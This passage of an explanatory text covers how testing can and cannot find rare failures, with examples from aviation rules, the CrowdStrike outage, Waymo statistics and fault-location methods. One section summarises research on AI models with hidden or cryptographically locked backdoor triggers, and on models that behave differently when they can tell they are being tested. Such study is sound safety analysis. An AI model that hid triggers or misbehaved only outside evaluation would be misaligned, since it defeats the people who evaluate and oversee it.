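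After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. The lever can no longer reach the dangerous position, so nobody has to remember to fit a padlock or check for one.

### Rules for latent failures in aircraft

Aviation regulators also prefer to remove latent failures where they can. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule for new designs of large aircraft, took effect in September 2024. Until then, US regulations did not prevent approval of an aircraft in which a latent failure could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers already scheduled inspections for such failures, but the regulations did not require these inspections.

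An average over a fleet can hide the danger to individual aircraft. Suppose a backup is dead on one aircraft in 100, and the main part fails once in 10 million flight hours. Across the fleet, both are out of action only once in a billion flight hours. But on an aircraft whose backup is dead, which the crew has no way of knowing, a catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as the fleet average.

The rule covers "significant" latent failures, meaning those that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must eliminate them where practical, and otherwise minimise how long they can stay hidden. These requirements do not apply if the system would meet the main safety limits even with the latent failure already present.

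Stricter conditions apply where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

- It is impractical to make the system tolerate more failures.
- Once a latent failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is "remote", which means that it is not expected to happen to each aircraft in its lifetime, but may happen several times across a number of aircraft of the same type.
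- For each failure that would complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The backup in the example would break the last condition, because it has failed on one aircraft in 100. If a backup fails silently once per million flight hours on average, the probability that it has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 flight hours, so inspecting it by then would keep it within the limit. Manufacturers must now include these inspections in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance schedule.

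The FAA first proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for all significant latent failures. It dropped this proposal after manufacturers and foreign regulators objected, and now treats the limit as one possible way to comply in the other cases. The final rule is close to one that the European regulator, EASA, adopted in January 2020.

### Is an unchecked backup still worth having?

In the thermostat example, redundancy improves safety for a long time even if nobody checks the individual channels. With one sensor and a yearly test, the average probability that the sensor is dead is 0.5%. With two sensors and only a yearly whole-system test, the average probability that both are dead is about 0.04% over the first ten years. Testing each sensor separately every year reduces this average to about 0.003%.

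A backup sensor that is never checked helps a lot at first, but less as the thermostat ages. Eventually one of the two sensors is almost certain to have failed, and the pair protects no better than a single sensor. The thermostat still passes its yearly test, so the owner sees no reason to replace anything.

Separate tests reduce the risk less if the same event can disable both channels, such as damp getting into two identical sensors. If 5% of sensor failures affect both sensors, these shared failures add about 0.025 percentage points to the average risk under either arrangement. That risk becomes roughly 0.07% with whole-system tests and 0.03% with separate ones, so separate tests cut it by a little more than half, compared with over 90% when the sensors fail independently. To reduce the remaining risk, the maker would have to use different kinds of sensor or protect them from the shared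 cause.

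## Triggers too rare or too well hidden for tests to hit

A test can reveal a fault only if it includes the trigger, which is the input or condition that makes the fault produce a failure. Suppose the thermostat's controller freezes if the owner changes the target at the exact moment the sensor sends a new reading, which happens once in a million changes. A tester who changes the target 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the freeze. But if the maker sells a million thermostats and each owner changes the target twice a day, about two thermostats will freeze every day.

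### How many tests it takes

Let ε be the probability that a randomly chosen test contains the trigger. The chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, which is close to e^(−mε) when ε is small. To bring this chance down to η, the tester needs about

m = ln(1/η)/ε

tests. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the thermostat needs about 3 million tests. A 99% chance takes 4.6 million. A trigger ten times as rare takes ten times as many tests.

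These figures apply only if every test with the trigger fails visibly. If masking or a weak oracle hides nine out of ten failures, the tester needs ten times as many tests.

By the same arithmetic, if a program passes all of m random tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 3/m of uses. According to Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, showing that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99%. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports that engineers ran the larger number of tests on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

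Millions of tests are practical if a computer can run and check them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a control algorithm that an ordinary computer could test at 320 cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine could try them all at that speed in less than four hours. Adding one more 8-bit number would multiply the time by 256, to 39 days, and adding another would raise it to 27 years.

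### What a run of passes establishes

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the program failed more often than the limit, a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5% chance. The chance that the program is as reliable as claimed is a different quantity, because it also depends on how reliable the program was likely to be before anyone tested it.

A run without failures is weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to expect. Suppose a tester initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 but, as Littlewood points out, only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000.

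If a test fails, the programmer will normally change the program and carry on. The change may introduce a new fault, and the earlier results put no limit on how bad it could be. Littlewood therefore recommends that, for safety systems, testers treat the changed program as a new one and restart the count from zero.

The limit applies to future use only if the inputs arrive in the same proportions as in the tests. Suppose the tests of the original thermostat, with its faulty sensor, imitate ordinary homes, where the dangerous combination of a cold room and a low target comes up once in a million readings. After 300,000 passes, the tester could claim a failure probability below 1 in 100,000. If somebody then installs the thermostat in an empty cottage and sets a low target, it will fail on most winter nights.

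Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the proportions be identical, because even a small difference can cause failures. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. The maker leaves maintenance sessions out of its records of past use as irrelevant. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new customer's system, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match those in the records.

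Some conditions that affect software may not look like inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of trouble-free records would not have revealed this dependence if the GPS signal had always been present.

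Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a customer who has logs of an operating system running for about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. They cannot see how anyone could show that the system's future inputs will follow the same distribution as those in the logs, even though 100 million hours seems more than enough for a demanding safety rating. An operating system keeps information from one moment to the next, so everything it receives between starting up and shutting down counts as a single input, and hardly any of these long sequences will ever happen twice.

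### One failure in a billion missions

Some systems have to be far more reliable than the thermostat. For flight-control software in civil aircraft, the usual requirement is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to check such a figure by testing.

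Their main example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

10 / (−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

which is about 1.14 million years. With ten copies running side by side, testers would wait 114,155 years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate. To demonstrate the target with 95% confidence, ten copies would have to run without any failure for about 340,000 years.

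Engineers have tried to save time with reliability growth models. They test a program, fix each fault they find and record how the failure rate falls. They then fit a curve to the record to predict the failure rate after the latest fix.

Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging, and the fitted curve showed each fix reducing it to about a quarter of its previous value. A system that handles ten inputs per second would need a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after programmers removed 23 faults. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the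 last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Real debugging shows the same diminishing returns on a smaller scale. Littlewood analysed a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after the 40th failure and 1,054 seconds after the 130th. The system became less than four times as reliable, but this took nearly 12 times as much testing. Common faults tend to show up first, so the ones that remain are harder to find and less worth removing. In data from nine IBM products, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

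Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives few inputs has fewer chances to fail on each mission, so it can meet the same target with a higher failure probability per input. If testers can also run each test much faster than inputs arrive in real use, testing takes a manageable amount of time. The table gives the expected time to see one failure for the same target, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

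| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli warn that this rarely helps in practice. Flight-control software needs at least about ten inputs per second, and testers cannot change that. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer. A person or program also has to check every answer. The exception does suit some emergency systems, which act rarely and start from the same state each time.

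These are limits on what testers can demonstrate in advance. Littlewood stresses that some systems have since proved extremely reliable in service, including the software in recent airliners. Their makers had to justify them by other means, such as good engineering practice and expert judgement, which he considers weaker than evidence from observed failures. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where equally competent engineers got it wrong.

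### Separately written versions

Another way to avoid these enormous test times is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, run them all, and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Testers could run a few million tests on each version and calculate the failure rate of the combined system from the results. At one input per second, the chance that the combined system fails in an hour would be about 1 in 100 million.

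Butler and Finelli show that if the versions are not independent, this probability could be anything from 0 to about 1 in 100, so the calculation is useless without evidence of independence. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

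Different teams tend to make similar mistakes. Littlewood adds that even teams with nothing in common will find some inputs harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, because their failures all fall among the same hard inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one in a million.

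Testing can expose this problem in unreliable programs, which fail often enough to study, but it cannot rule the problem out in very reliable ones. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would happen about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true rate is one in 10 million hours, about 300 times as high. After 100 years of testing, the chance of having seen a joint failure would be only 8%, and a clean record might persuade the testers that the versions were independent.

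Experiments show that several versions together are usually more reliable than one alone. But to find out how much more reliable a particular set is, testers have to measure how often its versions fail together, which brings back the original problem of testing for rare failures.

### Combinations of inputs

A trigger may consist of several ordinary settings that rarely occur together. A program with 20 settings, each with five possible values, has 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. At 1,000 tests per second, trying them all would take about 3,000 years.

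Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, examined records of past failures and counted how many factors, meaning settings or inputs, had to have particular values for each failure to happen. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than a given number of factors. It is based on data from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010).

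| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | | 100% |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | | |

No failure in these records needed more than six factors. Testers can therefore aim to cover every combination of a few factors instead of every combination of all of them. This takes far fewer tests because each test covers many small combinations at once. With three on/off switches, four tests cover all four combinations of every pair. One test has all three switches off, and each of the others has a different pair on and the third switch off. With ten switches, 13 tests cover every combination of any three, while covering every combination of all ten takes 1,024.

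The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t factors grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the total number of factors and v is the number of values each can take. Adding factors therefore adds relatively few tests, but raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, suggest two to three times vᵗ as a rough estimate for 20 factors. For the program with 20 settings of five values, covering every combination of four settings would take about 1,250 to 1,900 tests, compared with 95 trillion for every combination of all 20.

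This is a strong reply to the claim that testers can only sample a negligible fraction of the possible cases, but the evidence has gaps. The medical figures come from 109 product recalls, because the other 233 reports of software-related recalls did not give enough detail about the conditions of the failure. A fault that needs ten factors might never have caused a recorded failure. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the remaining ones need more factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found no clear sign of this, because the medical devices were already on sale yet had some of the simplest triggers. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page updated in 2024, still recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

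Many programmers test only pairs, which would have missed between 3% and 38% of the failures in the table. The method is also less suited to failures that depend on a long sequence of events, and it does not solve the oracle problem.

A more basic limit is that the method combines factors using whatever values testers have chosen for each. Most real inputs, such as temperatures, can take a huge number of values, so testers divide them into a few groups and try one value from each. If they choose the groups badly, they can miss a trigger that involves only one factor. Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight because its horizontal velocity, higher than Ariane 4's had ever been, led to a value too large for a number conversion in the software.

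### The field that CrowdStrike never varied

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. The crashes affected airlines, hospitals and supermarkets, among others.

CrowdStrike's program checks for signs of an attack by comparing activity on the computer with a set of rules. The company often sends out new rules without changing the program. In February 2024 it added a new type of rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 fields to compare, but the program supplied only 20 values.

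The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field of every rule held a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, because the program then did not look up the 21st value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in that field. When the program tried to look up the 21st value to compare with the pattern, it read past the end of its list and crashed. The program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed too.

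CrowdStrike's automated tests of the new type of rule used a fixed set of 12 cases on every supported version of Windows. The hand-picked rules in these tests all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate stress test used a rule designed to match any possible value, so it did not expose the mismatch either. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard in that field, and they worked for months.

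In the formula, ε was zero, so CrowdStrike could not have found the fault by repeating its tests, and the months of successful use added no evidence about it. But the trigger involved only one factor, so tests that tried both a wildcard and a specific pattern in each field could have exposed it. The company has since added tests with specific patterns in every field.

CrowdStrike also had a program that inspected each new set of rules before release. But this program took the number of fields from the same definition, so it also checked the rules as if there would be 21 values. The faulty update passed for much the same reason that the thermostat's display misled the tester in the cold chamber.

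Comparing the two numbers would have found the fault without running any rules. The company wrote this check for its build tools on the day of the outage, and found no other type of rule with the same problem. It also made the program check the length of the list before reading from it, and began to release new rules to small groups of computers first. With a staged release, far fewer computers crash when the trigger appears, though the trigger is not found any sooner.

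### Where the numbers are large enough

Driverless cars show that statistics can work when failures are not too rare and the testing takes place in real use. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier than that average, its maker must record about 300 million miles without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two to about 630 million.

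The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) reported 220 million miles without a human driver in five areas by the end of March 2026. It put the total at over 270 million by the end of June. Waymo is therefore close to the distance needed for a claim about deaths. Driving that far would still show only that the cars are no worse than people, and proving that they are slightly better would take much longer.

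For less severe crashes, the evidence is already strong. Through March 2026, Waymo counted 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference was 47 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 50 for human drivers. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about eight, so chance cannot explain the difference.

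This case is easier than flight software for several reasons. People already accept a fairly high rate of crashes from human drivers, a serious crash is hard to miss, and the company has a large fleet collecting miles at the same time. The miles also come from the streets where the cars carry passengers. But the company updates the software, so treating all the miles as one test assumes that no update made the cars much worse. The results also apply only to similar conditions, and cars that have driven mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco have driven very little in snow.

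### Hidden triggers in AI models

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the example of snow to introduce a more general problem. An AI model may behave badly only on inputs that are rare in its evaluation but common in use. The same problem would arise with a model that could tell when someone was testing it.

Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a set of trigger inputs. An input is a trigger with probability at most ε in the evaluation and at least δ in use. Each output has a harm score between 0 and 1, and L is the difference in average score between trigger inputs and other inputs. The two models' average scores therefore differ by at least δL in use.

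Suppose an evaluator tries m random inputs from the evaluation and then estimates the average harm in use. With probability (1 − ε)^m or more, none of the inputs is a trigger and the results are the same for both models. The evaluator then has to give the same estimate for both, and it must be wrong for at least one. Srivastava proves that for one of the two models, the estimate will on average be off by at least

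(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose a model is harmless without a trigger and as harmful as possible with one, and triggers make up one in a million evaluation inputs but a tenth of inputs in use. After 100,000 tests, the estimate of harm in use will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average, when the true figure is either 0% or 10%. More tests would eventually find a trigger, which would show that the model is unsafe but not how often triggers occur in use.

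An evaluator can also be adaptive and choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. To rule out any benefit from this, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that they have no pattern to learn. Each query then has a probability ε of hitting one, however cleverly the evaluator chooses it, and the average error in the worst case is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This covers a wider range of evaluators, but the result is much weaker because ε has replaced δ. Triggers scattered at random will on average be as rare in use as in the evaluation. If they make up one input in a million, the theorem guarantees an average error of less than one in four million, which hardly matters unless a single failure would be a disaster. Triggers in real models probably have patterns, such as a topic or writing style, and a skilled evaluator can look for them.

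In both theorems, the unsafe model's fault shows only on trigger inputs. Srivastava chose these models as worst cases and does not claim that ordinary training produces them.

Srivastava also considers a white-box evaluator, who can look inside the model with a probe, a tool that guesses from the model's internals whether an input is a trigger. The quality of the probe, γ, is the share of triggers it recognises plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the harm in use to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, the paper gives a sufficient number of samples as

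(18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

This formula does not include how rare triggers are in the evaluation. But Srivastava also gives the white-box evaluator, and not the black-box evaluators, samples of the inputs that the model receives in use, where triggers are common. The formula therefore does not show that looking inside a model is enough by itself to remove the problem.

An evaluator who has such samples hardly needs the probe. Suppose the evaluator wants an estimate within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. The formula then requires about 62,000 samples from use and as many from the evaluation. An evaluator who can see only outputs, but can score them on samples from use, could average the scores instead. By a standard inequality, that would take about 740 samples. The improvement therefore comes from access to real inputs, and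 the theorem does not show what inspection would add without that access.

Srivastava's derivation also has a mistake. It corrects the measured harm for the probe's errors, but the correction fails even in simple cases. If triggers do not affect the harm, and the probe correctly classifies 90% of ordinary inputs but only 60% of trigger inputs, the corrected figure for trigger inputs is 60% too high. The formula is therefore unsuitable for planning an evaluation. A good probe may still be useful, for instance for recognising a trigger that evaluators have thought of but cannot reproduce.

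### Triggers that someone has locked

Someone who wants to hide a trigger can make it practically impossible to find. Srivastava's last negative result uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key called the trapdoor. Each input to the model has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if applying the function to the second part gives the first.

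Whoever holds the key can turn any input into a trigger by working out a second part that matches the first. An evaluator without the key has to guess. If each part is 128 bits long, a random guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, and finding a match at a billion guesses per second would take about 10²² years on average. Adaptive testing does not help, because every wrong guess gets a normal answer. Srivastava concludes that no evaluator with realistic computing time can do noticeably better than chance at telling the unsafe model from the safe one.

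The result assumes that such functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also requires that the evaluator be unable to compute the function. An evaluator who could extract the function from inside the model could pick any second part, compute the matching first part and set off the trigger at once, without knowing the key.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues had already studied a related problem, in which a dishonest company trains a model for a customer and adds a backdoor, a secret way to change the model's output by slightly altering the input. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can hide the backdoor so well that a customer who only queries the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which its output differs from that of the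 same model without the backdoor. For some simple kinds of model, they proved that the backdoor can stay hidden even from a customer who can examine the whole model and its training data.

These proofs show that undetectable backdoors are possible, not that any existing model has one. Someone would have to plant a backdoor deliberately, so a customer who trusts everyone involved in training has little reason to expect one. Without that trust, the customer cannot rule out a backdoor by running more tests.

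## From a failed test to the faulty part

When a test fails, the tester learns that something is wrong, but often not which part to repair. Finding that part is called fault location. It needs different evidence from detection, because any part that helped produce the wrong output could be faulty, and faults in different parts can produce exactly the same output.

### Eight suspects

Suppose eight parts work in a chain. Each should add 1 to the number it receives, so the output should be the input plus 8. If one part is faulty and adds 2, an input of 10 gives 19 instead of 18, whichever part it is. Every other input also gives an output that is 1 too high, so no number of end-to-end tests can show which of the eight parts is faulty.

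Three measurements between the parts are enough to find the fault. With an input of 10, the number after the fourth part should be 14. If it is 15, the fault is in the first four parts, and if it is 14, the fault is in the last four. A second measurement, in the middle of that group, narrows the fault to two parts, and a third narrows it to one. Each measurement halves the number of parts that could be faulty, so a chain of 1,000 parts would take about ten measurements.

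End-to-end tests can separate two faults only if some input makes them produce different outputs. Suppose the fifth part were designed to double its number instead of adding 1. It would also double an extra 1 from any of the first four parts, making the output 2 too high, while an extra 1 from any of the last three parts would make it only 1 too high. The size of the error would then narrow the fault to a group of parts, but not to a single part.

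The three-step search works only if the tester knows the right value at each point, the fault shows every time and there is only one fault. If the second and seventh parts are both faulty, the search finds the second, and the output is still wrong after that part is repaired. Allowing for several faults also creates many more combinations to consider. Debany (1991), in *Digital Logic Testing and Testability*, considered a small arithmetic chip with 112 logic gates. It has 522 possible faults in which one signal line is stuck at 0 or 1, 135,720 in which two lines are stuck, and over 300 billion in which two to five are stuck. Most practical tools for creating chip tests therefore assume a single fault.

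### Choosing the next measurement

Few systems are simple chains, so the best place to measure is not always the middle. Model-based diagnosis, which AI researchers developed in the 1980s, starts from a description of how each part should behave. A program uses it to predict the value at every point, compares the predictions with engineers' observations, and works out which parts, if faulty, could explain any differences.

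Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams (1987) used a small circuit as an example in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, should each output 6. One adder, A1, adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and another, A2, adds those of M2 and M3. Both sums should be 12, but A1 gives 10 and A2 gives 12. M2 cannot be the only faulty part, because a wrong value from it would have made both sums wrong. So either M1 or A1 is faulty, or there are at least two faults, such as errors in M2 and M3 that cancel out in A2's sum.

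If faults are rare and equally likely in every part, M1 and A1 each have a nearly 50% probability of being faulty. Measuring M1's output would almost settle which one it is, since 4 would point to M1 and 6 to A1. Measuring M2's output would almost certainly give 6, which wouldn't distinguish between them. For each possible measurement, the program calculates how much entropy, the measure of information introduced earlier, would remain on average among the possible explanations. It recommends the measurement that leaves the least. Here the entropy starts at about 1 bit, and it would fall to nearly 0 after measuring M1 but stay near 1 after measuring M2.

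A similar calculation can choose the next test when nobody can measure inside the system. Gonzalez-Sanchez, Piel and colleagues (2010), in *Prioritizing Tests for Software Fault Diagnosis*, illustrate the reasoning with a 13-line program that counts characters. Its sixth line counts each capital letter twice. They treat every line as equally suspect at first, and assume that a faulty line causes a failure in 90% of the tests that run it. After each test, they update the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

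P(line is faulty | result) = P(result | line is faulty) × P(line is faulty) / P(result)

The first test runs 11 lines and fails, so each line has a 9% probability of containing the fault. The second test runs all of them except lines 6 and 8 and passes, which raises the probability to 34% for each of those two. The third test fails without running line 8, which rules out line 8 and raises the probability for line 6 to 63%. By the fifth test, the probability for line 6 is 94%.

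A tester who wants to detect a failure quickly will choose tests that run code no earlier test has run, but locating the fault requires running some of the suspect code again without the rest. Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues point out that reading one line can rule out only that line, whereas a well-chosen test can rule out half the suspect code. On their benchmark programs, choosing tests this way reduced the combined effort of testing and debugging by up to 60% compared with the next best method.

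### Comparing passed and failed runs

Coverage-based location is cheaper to calculate. A tool records which lines each test runs and gives a high score to lines that run mostly in failed tests. Tarantula, one of the best-known formulas, is

score = F / (F + P)

where F is the share of failed tests that ran the line and P is the share of passed tests that ran it.

Abou Assi and colleagues use a function that should return the middle of three numbers:

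```
m = z;
if (y < z) {
    if (x < y) m = y;
    else if (x < z) m = y;    // should be m = x
} else {
    if (x > y) m = y;
    else if (x > z) m = x;
}
return m;
```

Five of their six tests pass: (3, 3, 5), (1, 2, 3), (3, 2, 1), (5, 5, 5) and (5, 3, 4). The sixth, (2, 1, 3), fails because the function returns 1 instead of 2. That test ran the faulty assignment, so F is 1. One of the five passing tests, (3, 3, 5), also ran it, so P is 0.2 and the score is 1/1.2, or 0.833.

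The test with (3, 3, 5) is coincidentally correct. It passes because x and y are both 3, so the wrong variable holds the right value. Without this test, P is 0 and the score rises to 1.0. The table gives the scores for every part of the function.

| Code | Score with all six tests | Score without (3, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty assignment | 0.833 | 1.0 |
| Comparison x < z | 0.714 | 0.8 |
| Comparison x < y | 0.625 | 0.667 |
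| m = z, comparison y < z, return m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 |

The faulty assignment comes first either way, but in a large program, many tests that pass by coincidence could push a faulty line far down the list. The formula also can't distinguish between lines that always run together, such as the three pieces of code that score 0.5. As with the parts of the chain, no observation tells them apart.

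Information about masking can break some of these ties. In *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Testability Information to Fault Localization*, Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues used a version of Voas's method to estimate how often a fault in each line would go unnoticed. Adding these rates to a Bayesian method reduced the effort wasted in searching for a single fault by up to 80%. However, a version that allowed for several faults did worse than a simple coverage formula on one of the seven small programs, and all the faults in the comparison were artificial.

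### Shrinking the input or the change

Delta debugging is a method for finding the part of an input that causes a failure. Suppose the thermostat with the faulty conversion table fails after eight logged events. The third event lowers the target to 7 °C, and in the sixth the room cools to 6 °C. A program replays the first four events and the last four separately. Neither half reproduces the failure, because it requires both the low target and the cold room.

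The program then leaves out smaller pieces. The thermostat still fails without the first two events, so the program discards them, and it later discards the last two for the same reason. Next it tries leaving out one event at a time and discards the fourth and fifth. Only the third and sixth events remain, and removing either makes the failure disappear.

Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt (2002) applied this method to the Mozilla web browser in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. The browser crashed after 95 user actions while printing a web page. Their program ran 139 automatic tests in 35 minutes and reduced the actions to three and the page from 896 lines to one. This identified what triggered the crash, but not which part of the browser was faulty. Similarly, in the thermostat example, an engineer would still have to work out why a low target and a cold room cause the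 failure.

The same method can find which change to a program caused a failure. In *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* (1999), Zeller examined a new version of the debugger GDB that had stopped working with DDD, a graphical program for controlling it. The old and new versions differed in 178,000 lines, and delta debugging found the responsible change within a few hours. The change had altered the wording of a message, so DDD could no longer interpret it. As with the thermostat's mismatched units, a programmer could have fixed either program.

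### Do these methods help programmers?

Researchers had mostly used artificial faults to compare methods of locating faults, and the results did not hold for real faults. Spencer Pearson and colleagues checked ten published claims that one method was better than another in *Evaluating and Improving Fault Localization* (2017). Their results on 2,995 artificial faults supported seven of the claims, though only three of the differences were large enough to matter. Their results on 310 real faults supported none of the claims.

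A good ranking may also be of little use to the person reading it. For *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso (2011) asked 34 programmers to find a fault in a Tetris game and another in a library that reads XML files. They report that a ranked list of suspicious lines helped the more skilled participants find the easier fault faster, but otherwise had no clear benefit. Moving the faulty line much higher or lower in the list made no significant difference. Participants jumped around the list instead of reading down it, and they often didn't understand what was wrong when they saw the faulty line.

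Language models can now both find and repair faults. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had fixed about 81% of the 500 real software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The model could read the code as well as run it, so this was not a black-box search. A repair counts if it passes the benchmark's tests, even if the model did not find the same fault as the original programmer. The original repairs were public, so the model may have seen some in training.

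### Equipment that passes on the bench

A technician who cannot reproduce a failure cannot trace it to a faulty part. Maintenance staff use the term "no fault found" when equipment fails in service but passes its tests in the workshop. For example, a cracked solder joint may lose contact only when the equipment is hot or vibrating. The technician may also have removed the wrong unit, or the user may have misunderstood how the equipment should work.

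In *An Investigation of "Cannot Duplicate" Failures* (1998), Williams and colleagues reported that such cases can make up more than 85% of the failures observed in aircraft electronics, though this is not a typical rate. For consumer electronics, the consultancy Accenture estimated in 2008 that 68% of returned products worked properly, 5% were defective, and customers had changed their minds about the rest. High rates of "no fault found" can therefore come from missed faults in one industry and from disappointed customers in another.

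Passing a bench test is weak evidence that a suspect unit has no fault. Suppose 70% of the units that technicians remove are faulty, and the bench test reveals 60% of the faults. Of every 100 units, 42 fail the test and 58 pass. Of the 58 that pass, 28 are faulty, so a unit with no fault found has a 48% chance of failing again after it returns to service.

The faulty part may also be hard to identify because the failure comes long after its cause. Debany calls the delay between a defect and the first wrong output "error latency". By the time an output is wrong, the conditions that would show where the trouble started may no longer exist.

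### Which agent made the mistake?

Teams of AI agents raise the same problem. In a typical team, one language model, the orchestrator, divides up the task, and others search the web, read files or write code. If the final answer is wrong, the developer wants to know which agent to change.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether language models could answer this question. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and 126 from teams that an algorithm built. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs. For each run, they identified the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

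The researchers tried three methods with the language model GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for finding the step, which was a different method, was right in 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%, so the model was barely better than chance at finding the step.

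These logs contain the messages that pass between the agents, the kind of intermediate information that was missing from the end-to-end tests of the chain. But nobody has a list of what each message should have been, so the model has to judge which half contains the fault, whereas in the chain a measurement shows this for certain. Searching 128 steps takes seven judgements, and if each is right 80% of the time, all seven will be right only 21% of the time.

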